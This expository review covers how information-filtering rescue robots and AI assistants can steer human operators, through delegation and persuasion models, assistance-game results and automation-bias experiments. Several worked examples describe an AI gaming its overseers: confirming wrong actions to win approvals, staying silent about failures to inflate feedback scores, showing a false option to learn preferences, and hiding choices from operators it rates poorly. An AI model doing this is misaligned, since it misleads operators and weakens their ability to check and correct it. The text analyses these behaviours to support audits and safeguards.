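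Prediction sets reflect the operator's values through the calibration cases, because somebody has to label the right answer in each. Ren and colleagues simulated a person who strongly prefers healthy food, and they suggest that a household robot could collect its cases from the person it will serve. This is harder for a rescue team whose operators change every shift. One operator may want a robot to go through a doorway where another would hold it back, and a threshold based on one person's answers gives no guarantee for the other. Choosing the target is also a value judgement, because choosing 85% over 95% means accepting more failures in exchange for fewer interruptions.

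A better model of the operator improves the calculations of what to show and when to ask, as long as the filter serves the operator's goals. The model predicts what the operator will do after seeing each possible display, so a filter with different goals could use it to steer the operator's decisions.

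## Theory: how a filter can steer the person who decides

Managers often have the right to make decisions that their subordinates know more about. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, show how real authority can then pass to the subordinates, even though the managers keep the formal authority to overrule any proposal and nobody breaks a rule.

### Why an uninformed operator says yes

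In the model, a boss and a subordinate choose among several projects that look alike until somebody investigates. Some projects would do serious harm, so neither person will pick one blindly. The boss's own investigation tells her what every project is worth with probability *E*, and the subordinate's succeeds with probability *e*. A boss who has learned the answer picks her favourite project, which is worth *B* to her. If only the subordinate has learned it, he proposes his own favourite, which is worth α*B* to her on average. The number α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how closely their interests agree. Before the cost of investigating, the boss's expected payoff is:

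*E* · *B* + (1 − *E*) · *e* · α · *B*

An operator who cannot check a robot's summary is like a boss whose investigation has failed. Suppose a robot recommends where rescuers should dig, with *E* = 0.2, *e* = 0.9, α = 0.7 and *B* = 100. The operator's own knowledge settles 20% of the decisions and the robot's recommendation settles 72%. In the other 8%, neither has any useful information. The expected payoff is 20 + 50.4 = 70.4. An operator who refused every recommendation she could not verify would get only 20, so approving them is rational, even though each is worth 30 units less on average than the best choice.

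Unlike the subordinate in the model, a robot has no career or comfort of its own to consider, so any shortfall in α comes from the people who built or configured it. They may have trained it on a target that only approximates what rescuers need, or set a penalty for battery use that biases it toward nearby sites.

Better robots make checking less worthwhile. In the model, the benefit of a small increase in *E* is proportional to (1 − α*e*)*B*, which is 37 with these numbers. If α and *e* both rise to 0.95, it falls below 10. A sensible operator then checks less, and more decisions follow the robot's recommendations. Aghion and Tirole find that overload and urgency also reduce checking. A boss with little time before a deadline makes only a cursory investigation, or none at all if α is high enough.

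Such an operator still has some leverage if the robot can supply what Aghion and Tirole call hard information, which the other party can verify at once. A photograph that shows a hand is hard information, while the label "confirmed" is soft. In a variant of the model where one of the serious options would harm the boss, she can refuse to sign until the subordinate produces evidence that the proposal is not that option. An operator with no time to survey a building could insist on a picture showing that the dig will not bring down a slab.

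Giving up the right to decide is harder to justify than following advice. For fixed values of *E* and *e*, the formulas imply that keeping the right is worth *E* · *e* · (1 − α) · *B* more than giving it away, or 5.4 units in the example. The gain comes from cases where both sides are informed and disagree. Delegation is worthwhile in the model because a subordinate whom nobody can overrule investigates harder or accepts lower pay, but neither reason applies to a robot. However, if the operator is informed in only 2% of cases, keeping the right is worth about half a unit, and even a short wait for the operator's answer could lose more than that.

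Aghion and Tirole also describe an intermediate arrangement in which the subordinate acts without approval and the boss can reverse the action, but only at some loss. She reverses it only when the mistake would be worse than that loss. The veto queries in Petersen and von Stryk's design are similar. Once a robot has climbed halfway up a staircase, the operator has reason to let a small mistake stand.

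### Winning approvals from a rational operator

A filter also influences the operator by determining what evidence reaches her. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) introduced the standard model with the example of a prosecutor and a judge. In Bayesian persuasion, a sender chooses a rule that links the true state of the world to a message, and cannot change or conceal the message the rule produces. The receiver knows the rule, sees the message, updates her beliefs correctly and does what is best for her.

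Their numbers also apply to a robot. Suppose an operator approves an action if it is at least 50% likely to be right, and 30 of every 100 proposed actions are right. With no further information, the operator rejects them all. The robot's sensors identify the right actions without error, but its developers have rewarded it only for approvals. It reports "confirmed" for all 30 right actions and for 30 of the 70 wrong ones. A "confirmed" action is then exactly 50% likely to be right, so the operator approves all 60, half of which are wrong. That is twice the 30 approvals a fully honest robot would have received.

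The operator reasons correctly and may know exactly how the robot works. The rule lets through as many wrong cases as the operator's threshold allows. If it let through one more, a "confirmed" action would be right only 30 times in 61, and the operator would reject everything. The message "not confirmed" is completely reliable, because leaving out a right case would waste a possible approval.

The operator also gains nothing from the robot. Rejecting every action gives the correct decision in 70 cases out of 100. With the robot's reports, the operator correctly approves 30 actions and correctly rejects 40, which is also 70 correct decisions. Honest reports from the same sensors would have raised this to 100.

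An operator who approves more readily receives less information. With a threshold of 40%, the robot can get 75 approvals, 45 of them wrong. At 30%, it can get all 100 without sending anything informative. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove more generally that aligning the two sides' preferences more closely can make the sender's best signal less informative.

The model's strongest assumption is that the sender sticks to the rule. This seems more natural for software than for a prosecutor, since a program applies the same test to every case until somebody changes it. The word "confirmed" need not be a lie if it means only that a case passed the test. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender who cannot commit to a rule can gain no more from communication than one who can. Their result describes the best possible rule for winning approvals, but it does not show that ordinary training would find that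 rule.

### What inspection and audits change

Kamenica and Gentzkow note that even a little more evidence would help the judge after an incriminating report. Suppose the operator can open the raw data behind each "confirmed" report, and that doing so exposes half of the wrong actions without casting doubt on any right ones. The operator then approves 45 actions, of which 15 are wrong, and decides correctly in 85 of 100 cases.

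That improvement lasts only if the robot's rule stays the same. If developers retrain the robot to win approvals from operators who now inspect the data, the best rule confirms 60 of the 70 wrong cases. Inspection catches 30 of these, and the operator approves the other 30. The operator has then inspected 90 cases and approved 60 actions, half of them wrong, and again decides correctly 70 times. In this example, inspection still improves decisions after retraining only if it exposes more than four-sevenths of the wrong cases. If it exposes 80%, the robot can get at most 14 wrong actions approved, even if it confirms every case.

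An audit that only publishes the rule would change nothing in the original example, because the operator already knows it. Publication helps an operator who has misjudged the filter. If the operator believes every "confirmed" message, a robot could confirm all 100 cases and get 70 wrong actions approved. An operator who knows the rule can ignore the message, and so does no worse on average than without the robot. An auditor who can change the rule achieves more. If the auditor lets the robot confirm at most 10% of wrong cases, the operator approves 37 actions, 30 of them right, and decides correctly in 93 of the 100 cases.

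The operator could also adopt a stricter standard, such as a 90% threshold, which allows only about 3 wrong approvals. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that a receiver who could commit to refusing whenever any doubt remained would force the sender to reveal everything. Real sensors always leave some doubt, so that policy would stop a rescue altogether. A high threshold is more practical, but it works only if operators keep to it even when an action with a 60% chance of being right looks worth approving.

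These examples involve one yes-or-no question at a time. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, consider a person who must guess several yes-or-no facts while an AI tries to get as many "yes" guesses as possible. Among the signals that are best for the AI, they take the one that helps the person most. They prove that this signal can raise the person's expected score to at most one and a half times the score without it, and they construct a case with six facts in which the gain is about 26%. If the facts are independent, their bound allows no gain, which matches the 70 correct decisions with and without the robot. A self-serving filter may therefore still be somewhat useful when its findings are connected, for example when the condition of one room is evidence about the condition of the next.

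What an operator can infer from a selective display also depends on whether the operator considers how the information was selected. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) treats the choice of which features to highlight as a signal in Kamenica and Gentzkow's sense, and models both naive and sophisticated readers. When the robot using Horvitz and Barry's formula showed only negative thermal readings, a sophisticated operator could treat the absence of a reading as a warning.

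### Robots that share the operator's goals

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) proves that a robot with the same goals as its operator sometimes has a reason to hide information. An assistance game has two players, a person and an AI assistant, who receive the same reward. Only the person knows what that reward depends on, so the assistant has to learn it. In the partially observable version, each player sees only part of the world, and the assistant's actions can affect what the person sees.

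An assistant's action interferes with observations if another available action would have had the same effect on the world and given the person strictly more information. One signal is more informative than another if someone could produce the second by deleting or scrambling parts of the first, without looking at the world again.

In the simplest case, the assistant does better by giving the person more information. Suppose the assistant installs CUDA, a software package, on a remote machine where logging is off, and the installation works half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment that yields +1 if the package works and −2 if it does not. Without a log, running the experiment has an expected payoff of −0.5, so the person should not run it. If the assistant turns logging on first, the person runs the experiment only after a successful installation, and the expected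 payoff is +0.5. Emmons and colleagues prove that whenever the assistant has no information that the person lacks, the pair can do as well as possible without any interference.

The result changes when the assistant has private information. In the next example, the person asks for a list of available versions of the package, and only the assistant knows which versions work with the other software on the machine. It cannot send a message, but it can remove items from the list. The best policy is to remove every incompatible version, so that whatever the person picks will work. The person can treat the shortened list as complete and does not need to know that anything was removed.

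This seems to contradict the rule that free information never hurts an ideal reasoner. Emmons and colleagues resolve the conflict by looking at the assistant's whole policy instead of a single action. A shortened list gives less information to someone who doesn't know the policy, but someone who knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions can tell which ones are compatible, which the full list would not show. They prove that the players never need a policy that leaves the person less informed, when what the person can infer from the policy is counted, provided that the person also plays optimally.

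If communication from the assistant to the person is free and unlimited, the assistant doesn't need to hide items, because it can say which versions work. Emmons and colleagues doubt that this solves the problem in practice, since messages take time and people may misunderstand them.

### Disguised questions and shorter manuals

The assistant may also interfere to learn what the person wants. In another example, a person chooses between two computers for a job. She cares a lot about whether a machine is built for graphics processors or ordinary ones, and only slightly about the brand of the ordinary processor. Both machines on offer are of the ordinary kind, so if the assistant displayed them honestly, her choice would reveal only which brand she prefers. The assistant instead makes one of them look like a graphics machine and learns from her choice which kind she prefers. It can then choose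 the right kind when it later has to decide for her.

The robot and the person could avoid any disguise by agreeing that picking the first machine means "I prefer graphics processors", whatever the machines really are. Emmons and colleagues consider this implausible because it requires her to ignore her preference between the machines in front of her. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) makes the related point that, in assistance games generally, what a robot can infer from an action depends on the person's entire way of acting. The same click could mean a preference for a brand or an answer in code.

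Letting the person tell the assistant her preferences removes this incentive. The channel has to run in that direction, because in the case of the computers the incentive remains even when the assistant can send her any message. With channels in both directions, the pair can always reach an optimal solution without interference. This is a practical reason to let robot operators volunteer what matters to them instead of only answering the questions on the screen.

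The remaining incentive comes from human error. Emmons and colleagues use Boltzmann rationality, a standard model in which people usually pick the better option but make more mistakes when the options are close in value. A person must choose between two settings for a command, one worth 0 and the other worth either 1 or 7 with equal probability. A full manual shows which setting is better and by how much, while a summary shows only which is better.

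With the summary, the person always sees a choice between 0 and an average of 4. At the error rate in the paper's example, this person chooses correctly about 98% of the time and earns 3.93 on average. With the manual, the person is almost never wrong when 7 is at stake but picks the worse setting 27% of the time when only 1 is at stake, and so earns 3.86 on average, slightly less than with the summary. Neither side has private information here, and the calculation does not count the time saved by reading less, which is a more familiar reason to omit information.

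That result depends heavily on the model of error. An operator who chose more carefully after learning the exact stakes might well do better with the manual.

### A simulated choice among five products

Emmons and colleagues then simulated a game in which hiding has both a benefit and a drawback. Each of five products has two qualities, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and is worth their sum. The person sees the first quality of every product, and the assistant sees the second quality of some. The assistant cannot speak, but it can hide products. Its best policy is to hide those with the lowest second quality, counting a quality it cannot see as 0.5. The researchers varied how reliably the person chose and how much the assistant could see, and ran 30,000 trials for each setting.

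The rules of the game also determine exact averages for two extreme kinds of people. In this example, the assistant sees the second quality of two products.

| Products hidden | Person who picks at random | Person who always picks the best visible product |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 1.29 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 1.21 |

If the assistant hides four products, the person has no choice left. This policy is best when the person picks at random and worst when the person picks well, in which case the assistant should hide only one. In the simulations, too, the assistant did best by making the choice itself when the person chose almost at random. As the person became more reliable, hiding many products wasted more of what the person knew. An assistant with no private observations lowered the payoff with every product it hid. The more observations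 an assistant had, the more reason it had to hide products, up to a limit.

How much a robot should filter depends on an estimate of the operator's competence. A robot that rates a good operator too low will take over the decision to serve that operator's goals. The operator would then have fewer chances to show that the estimate was wrong.

### Training on the judgments of people who saw only part

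Developers often give AI systems goals by asking people to compare examples of behaviour and training the system to produce what they prefer. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually assumes that the judges saw everything that happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) examines what happens when they see only part of it. The system then learns to maximise how good its behaviour looks to the judges, given what they see and what they believe about the rest.

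They define two ways for this to go wrong. In deceptive inflation, the system makes people overestimate its performance more than they would if it behaved in the truly best way, and its apparent performance rises as a result. In overjustification, the system corrects people's underestimate of its performance, but doing so makes its real performance worse. They compare this with a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work was sound and leaves no time to plan the next step.

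A small example shows both. Suppose a robot searches rooms, and reviewers score its missions from the messages it sends. A successful search is worth 10, but sending a long report to prove it uses up time worth 1. A failed search is worth 0 if the robot reports the fault and −2 if it doesn't, because then nobody sends a second robot. When the reviewers receive no message, they believe there is a 75% chance that the search succeeded, so they score the mission 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 2 = 7.

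| Result of the search | Message | Real value | Reviewers' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | None | 10 | 7 |
| Success | Long report | 9 | 9 |
| Failure | Fault report | 0 | 0 |
| Failure | None | −2 | 7 |

The best robot would stay quiet after a success and report every failure. Training on the scores instead produces a robot that reports successes at length and stays quiet about failures. If half the searches succeed, the real value falls from 5 to 3.5 while the average score rises from 3.5 to 8. Lang and colleagues prove more generally that if each situation always produces the same observation, and the behaviour that looks best differs from the behaviour that is best, the trained system must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

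Their examples involve a software assistant that can suppress error messages or produce needlessly detailed logs. In small experiments with simulated judges, the learned behaviour switched from hiding errors to installing honestly at exactly the level of suspicion the theory predicted. Emmons and colleagues contrast their logging example with this result. The assistant in the game turns the log on because its reward depends on the real outcome, whereas training from feedback rewards how the log looks.

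Judges who knew exactly how the system behaved and reasoned perfectly would not be fooled on average. In the search example, they would soon learn to read silence as failure. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. They also tried a partial remedy, a training method that accounts for what the judges could see and believe. In four tests where the ordinary method failed, the revised method found the best behaviour three times, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. In the remaining test, the system still hid errors because the judges' comparisons fitted more than one account of what they wanted, including one that rewarded hiding errors.

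### From the models to robots in use

None of this shows how often a deployed robot steers its operator. The simulations use simulated people, and Emmons and colleagues leave tests with human subjects to future work. They also cite experiments in which training on human feedback taught language models to mislead people, so the danger is more than hypothetical for text. A search robot with a fixed rule for warm shapes has no such training, so it could not learn to hide its faults this way, although its designers could still have chosen a poor rule.

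The persuasion model requires a lot of shared knowledge. *Trust-Aware Embodied Bayesian Persuasion for Mixed-Autonomy* (2025), which applies the model to settings that mix human and autonomous agents, assumes, among other things, that both sides know each other's payoffs and start from the same beliefs. In a discussion titled *Bayesian persuasion* on the forum LessWrong, one contributor doubts that anyone could list the possible states of the world in most practical cases. That objection is weaker for narrow questions, such as whether a shape is a victim, than for an operator's decision about where to send a whole team.

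Optimal play also can't be computed for most real problems, because the difficulty grows explosively with the size of the game. *AssistanceZero* (2025) reports that a common training method produced an assistant that gave a simulated person no help with a building task in the video game Minecraft. A new method that plans ahead produced an assistant that did help, in a setting with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. This result takes assistance games beyond toy examples, but it does not show whether such an assistant would hide information from a person who sees only part of the scene.

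Other recent models focus on when a person should step in. *The Oversight Game* (2025) examines how to use a limited capacity for oversight, without trying to learn the person's goals. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026), both sides have private information. In each round, the AI chooses whether to act or ask, and the person chooses whether to trust or oversee it without seeing the AI's choice. If the AI acts, the person cannot override it, and the AI never learns which choice the person made. It therefore learns about the person's values only in rounds when it asks. A robot that seldom asks could stay wrong about its operator's values for a long time, even if it updates its beliefs perfectly.

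### Could an operator tell help from manipulation?

A shortened list looks the same whether the software removed the options that would fail or the options that would have competed with its own proposal. In theory, software that shares the operator's goals would remove only the first kind, but the operator cannot tell from the screen whether it shares those goals.

One possible test is to tell the operator the filtering rule. If the operator then learns more from the filtered display than from the unfiltered one, as with the list of compatible packages, the hiding was a form of communication. However, the test is too strict for some helpful cases. The short summary of the manual leaves out information even for a reader who knows the rule, yet it improves the decision in the model. The disguised question about computers also fails the test, and this seems right, because the assistant means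 well but shows the person something false and relies on her believing it. A rescue robot that invented a victim to learn its operator's priorities would be hard to defend whatever its goals, since it could ask about them directly.

The alternative is to compare results with and without the filter, judged by the operator's own standards. In the persuasion example, the operator would make 70 correct decisions out of 100 either way. Because the robot's sensors are perfect, this lack of improvement would be a clear warning. A review of only the 40 cases that the robot declined to confirm would find no errors, because it was right to decline them all. If developers had rewarded the robot for interrupting the operator less, the errors would be among the cases it never sent. A sound audit has to sample both the cases the robot confirms or sends and those it does not, and find out what was really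 there in each.

An operator has little chance of noticing a manipulative filter during a single shift. If the operator approves ten actions and a decent filter's confirmations are right 70% of the time, five or fewer of the ten will still be right on about 15% of shifts. With a manipulative filter whose confirmations are right only half the time, seven or more will be right on about 17% of shifts. A rescue service that pooled several hundred approvals could easily tell the two filters apart, provided it recorded what the rescuers found. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could disclose when they interfere with observations and let users override the interference. Those controls would give an operator who suspects a filter some way to act during the shift.

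## Laboratory experiments on operators who rely on filtered information

Disclosure and override controls help only if operators use them. Since the 1980s, psychologists and engineers have studied how people work with machines that select information or propose actions. In most of their experiments, the machine is usually right, but the researchers make it err at chosen moments and count how often people notice.

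### Information alone or a recommended action

In *Status or Recommendation* (Crocoll and Coury, 1990), people identified aircraft in a simulated air-defence task. A decision aid gave one group information about each aircraft's status, another group a recommendation, and a third group both. When the aid was wrong, performance fell more among people who had only its recommendation than among people who had only its status information.

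Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, made a similar comparison with trained operators. They had 27 commercial pilots each fly 20 landing approaches in a moving simulator. Ice formed on the wings in eight approaches, on the tailplane in eight and nowhere in four. The location matters because a pilot whose wing is stalling should lower the nose and add power, while a pilot whose tailplane is stalling should pull back and retract the flaps. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a "status" display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a "command" display that showed what to do. The displayed information was right 70% of the time.

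*Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) reports stall rates for both displays combined. Pilots stalled 30% of the time without an aid, 18% when they had an aid and it was right, and 89% when it was wrong. At 70% reliability, the rates with an aid average out to about 39% (0.7 × 18 + 0.3 × 89), so the aid increased stalls overall. It would have had to be right about 83% of the time to match the rate without an aid. The break-even point could be higher, since pilots would probably check a more reliable aid less.

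The simulator also reproduced the shaking that ice causes in the airframe or the controls, so a pilot with a wrong display still had some evidence from the aircraft itself. However, that evidence is hard to interpret. In a survey by the same research programme, 93% of 386 regional airline pilots said they detected ice mainly by looking for it, and a pilot cannot always see the tailplane. An operator with so little independent evidence cannot easily catch a filter's mistake.

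Both displays improved performance when they were right and lowered it below the unaided level when they were wrong. Sarter and Schroeder found that wrong information was particularly harmful with the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions. They recommend status displays for high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues add an exception for emergencies such as a stall, where a pilot must respond at once and a command may be better even at the risk of an occasional wrong action.

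In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) tested 18 people on a targeting task that involved pairing enemy targets with the friendly units that should engage them. One form of support organised the relevant information. Three others proposed pairings, ranging from a list of possibilities to a single best choice. The researchers set the support to be right either 60% or 80% of the time.

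Reliable support made decisions faster. At 80% reliability, a wrong proposal reduced accuracy more than wrong information did, for all three forms of proposal. A list of options therefore did not protect people from a bad suggestion, which is discouraging for designs in which robots offer operators such a list. At 60% reliability, wrong information reduced accuracy as well.

Wrong recommendations thus usually do more harm than wrong information, but the difference depends on how much people trust the aid and what else they can see. This is probably because a person who receives information still has to work out what to do, and may notice an inconsistency while doing so. A recommendation lets the person skip that step. The same risk applies to Petersen and von Stryk's confirmation queries.

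### When the machine leaves something out

A wrong message at least gives the operator something to doubt. An omission leaves no trace on the screen, and the way a filter saves time makes omissions hard to catch. In the simplest model of visual search, the average time to find a target among *n* similar objects is:

time = *a* + *bn*/2

Here *b* is the time needed to inspect one object and *a* is the time needed to confirm and report the target. The formula divides by two because people find the target, on average, about halfway through. With 40 objects, half a second for each and two seconds to confirm, an unaided search takes 12 seconds. A perfect cue cuts this to two seconds because the operator doesn't look at the other objects. Skipping those objects also means missing a second victim if there is one among them.

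In *Target Cueing in Visual Search* (Yeh, Wickens and Seagull, 1999), participants searched a simulated landscape for targets, with cues pointing to some of them. The cues helped participants find the targets they expected, but drew their attention away from unexpected targets in the same scene.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) measured how often people miss events that a computer fails to announce. Students monitored gauges in a simulated flight task, and some had a computer that announced events and recommended responses. All the students knew that the gauges were always right. When the computer failed to announce an event, students who had it missed the event 41% of the time, compared with 3% for the same events among students without it. When the computer recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, students followed the recommendation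 65% of the time.

These students could have avoided every error by looking at the gauges. A search robot's operator may have no equivalent way to check, because the unfiltered data might be hours of video, or the robot might never have sent it out of the building.

Designers can usually reduce misses only by accepting more false alarms, and experiments with simulated robots suggest that the best balance differs between operators. In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Operator's Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Chen, Barnes and Kenny gave participants four simulated ground robots and a software assistant, RoboLeader, that could change the robots' plans as the mission developed. The assistant was right either 60% or 90% of the time, and its errors were mainly false alarms for some participants and mainly misses for others. The type of error affected how well people detected targets,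 edited routes and kept track of the situation.

*The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance of Gunner's and Robotics Operator's Tasks* (2008) describes a US Army experiment in which each participant worked as a gunner and a robot operator at the same time, with imperfect alerts for the gunner's targets. False alarms hurt performance more among people who rated themselves as good at controlling their attention, while misses hurt it more among people who rated themselves as poor at it. A plausible explanation is that the first group could check for targets on their own and lost confidence in an aid that kept interrupting them, while the second group depended on the alerts. A filter with one fixed threshold would then suit some operators better than others.

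### Why people stop checking

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed decades of such experiments in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. They call poor monitoring of an automated system "complacency" and report that it appears mainly when other tasks compete for attention. Automation bias covers both the omission errors and the wrongly followed advice in the flight task. They argue that complacency and automation bias overlap because both come from how people divide their attention.

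Complacency is partly a reasonable response to a reliable machine. Someone who has three tasks, one of them handled by an aid that is nearly always right, should spend most of their time on the other two. The operator in Aghion and Tirole's model, who approves recommendations that she cannot verify, reasons similarly. But people tend to check the aid even less than its reliability justifies.

Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not eliminate complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. They also describe people who looked at data that contradicted the aid and still followed the aid. An interface log can therefore record that an operator opened the thermal image before confirming a victim, but not whether the operator took in what the image contained.

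In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the engineering psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had explained why this problem gets worse as machines improve. Designers automate tasks because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the tasks they don't know how to automate. Operators must also watch for failures, although people are poor at watching for rare events. And they must take over in unusual conditions, which demand more skill than routine work, when automation has left them without daily practice. Very reliable systems may therefore need the largest investment in training.

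She argues that if a computer makes decisions because it can consider more information than a person can, or consider it faster, a person cannot properly check those decisions in real time. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. This argument applies directly to robots that filter information.

Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested how people perform when they have to take over from failed automation. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, participants made navigation decisions with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to give advice. The degree of control participants had over the decisions varied by group. After the expert system failed, those who had worked with more automation took longer to decide and had poorer situation awareness. They had trouble mainly with understanding the information rather than perceiving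 it. Endsley and Kiris attribute this to the shift from actively working out an answer to passively receiving one.

Out-of-the-loop problems matter more when people still hold the operator responsible. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) warns designers about turning active controllers into passive monitors, especially where society considers the monitor responsible for the system's real-world effects. A rescue operator who approves a robot's candidates all day is in roughly this position.

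### How the effects change with more automation

Individual experiments in this field are small, and their results often conflict. Linda Onnasch of the Technical University of Berlin and colleagues therefore combined 18 of them in a meta-analysis in 2014. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. The researchers counted automation as greater if it did more within one of the four stages of a task or extended to later stages.

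Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the meta-analysis ranked the conditions in each experiment and treated differences that were not statistically significant as ties. It then measured how closely the ranking by automation matched the ranking by each outcome, on a scale from −1 (the outcome always fell as automation increased) to +1 (it always rose).

| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
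|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Reported workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation was associated with better routine performance but worse performance after a breakdown. Researchers call this the "lumberjack effect", after the saying that the taller the tree, the harder it falls. The workload result is weaker than its average suggests, since six experiments found lower workload with more automation, four found no difference and two found higher workload.

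One of the 18 experiments, by Li, Wickens and colleagues, used a simulated robotic arm. It had the set's largest gain in routine performance and largest drop in workload, but also the largest loss of situation awareness.

The trade-off looked much steeper in the six experiments where automation moved from analysing information to selecting an action, with correlations of +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. This is the main evidence for the common advice that machines should provide information but leave decisions to people. However, the −0.90 figure comes from only two experiments, because the other four did not measure how people coped with a complete breakdown. The two results agree and are worth taking seriously, but they don't establish a precise boundary.

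The meta-analysis also defines failure narrowly, as the automation stopping and the person having to do the task by hand. A search robot that silently discards a victim keeps running, so the operator gets no signal to take over. The meta-analysis counted missed events and wrongly followed advice as signs of poor situation awareness, and its results there were more mixed. Of the 11 experiments, five found that situation awareness fell with more automation, four found no effect and two found an improvement.

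A robot that filters information and asks the operator for a decision stays on the safer side of the boundary if the operator really chooses the action. But the meta-analysis also recommends keeping people involved in carrying out actions, and in this design the robot carries them out.

Other researchers doubt that these results apply to complex work. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the predictions with expert operators in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator and did not find the expected trade-offs. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that the study was not a proper test, because if extra automation made no difference even when it worked, there was no benefit to weigh against a loss.

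In a related exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning argued that simple and complex systems differ in kind, and that researchers cannot reliably predict how people will perform in one from experiments on the other. They would prefer to base design principles on studies of complex work. The direction of the lumberjack effect seems credible because it agrees with what Endsley and Kiris and others found separately, but its size in a real control room is much less certain.

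### Experience with AI and willingness to follow it

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) studied automation bias on a much larger scale. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, they surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, asking them to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some participants received advice from a human analyst and others from an AI system, with different descriptions of how thoroughly its developers had tested it. The researchers then checked whether people changed their answers to match the advice.

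People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. Task difficulty, self-confidence and the description of the AI also affected how readily people followed its advice.

This result could be a problem for a rescue service that gives volunteers a half-day introduction to its robots, because they might end up near the level of experience at which the bias was strongest. But Horowitz and Kahn compared people who already differed in experience and did not train anyone, so the survey cannot show that a short course would cause the bias. They also sampled the general public, and military analysts or professional rescuers might behave differently.

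### Explanations, forced checking and displayed uncertainty

People often follow advice they should reject, so designers have tried adding explanations to it. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-Driven Decision Support* (Miller, 2023) reviews experiments on this and finds that explanations often had little effect on decisions, though some studies found an improvement. In several experiments, most participants barely engaged with the explanations. Some who did engage became overconfident, and in one experiment this happened even when the explanation contained nothing useful.

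Explanations take effort to read, and an operator who trusts the robot has little reason to make that effort. Explanations also usually present only the evidence for the robot's own answer. If a robot marks a warm shape as a victim and highlights the outline of an arm, the operator sees evidence for that conclusion but none for any other.

Forced checking is meant to make people think before they see the answer. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested three versions, in which people had to make their own decision before seeing a recommendation, ask to see it, or wait for it. These measures slightly reduced overreliance, mainly by helping people reject wrong recommendations. However, overall performance did not improve significantly, and participants liked the most effective designs least.

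Overall accuracy can stay the same when people reject more wrong advice if they also reject more good advice. Suppose a robot is right in 75 of 100 cases and the operator accepts every recommendation. If, under forced checking, the operator corrects six of the 25 wrong recommendations but also overrules six of the 75 right ones, the final decision is still right in 75 cases. Forced checking is therefore most useful where following a bad recommendation is much worse than rejecting a good one. It also takes time, so it is hard to justify for every query from a robot that sends dozens an hour.

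Leaving out the computer's recommendation sometimes works better. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) describes an experiment by Gajos and Mamykina in which people who saw an explanation without a recommendation made better decisions and learned more. It also describes work by Ma and colleagues, who showed the recommendation only when the computer was more likely than the person to be right in that case. Participants thought more independently and relied less on wrong advice. However, if the computer overestimates the person's accuracy, it withholds help the person needs.

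The best evidence for displaying uncertainty comes from trained pilots. *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) tested a type of display that the icing programme had planned, one that continuously updated the aid's reliability. Thirty instructor pilots flew simulated approaches with icing. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, and half also saw its current confidence. Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls, judged the aid's accuracy better, and were more likely to reverse their first response when that response did not work.

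An operator who is given a single reliability figure has to be equally suspicious all the time, which isn't practical. A figure that changes shows the operator when to be suspicious, but only if it is accurate. A robot that is confidently wrong about a half-buried victim would display high confidence when the operator needed a warning.

Prediction sets can also communicate uncertainty, since a longer set means a less certain prediction. Kornowicz cites an experiment by Cresswell and colleagues in which sets built with conformal prediction made people more accurate at classifying images. This supports the way KnowNo asks its questions. However, people classifying images can see the whole image, while KnowNo's operator may depend on a robot's description of the room.

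None of the experiments in the Berlin meta-analysis let participants experience an automation failure during training. Other research has found that people use an aid differently after such training. Such training would be fairly easy to arrange for rescue robots, since an instructor could hide a known target from the filter during an exercise and then show the operator what happened.

### Evidence for and against each option

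Miller proposes a larger change, which he calls evaluative AI. The machine may help narrow down the options, but the person chooses which ones to examine. The machine then presents evidence for and against each, without recommending an answer. If a robot detects a warm shape that might be a victim, it might list body-like proportions and slight movement as evidence for a victim, and a nearby hot pipe as evidence against. The operator could then ask for the evidence for and against the shape being a piece of machinery.

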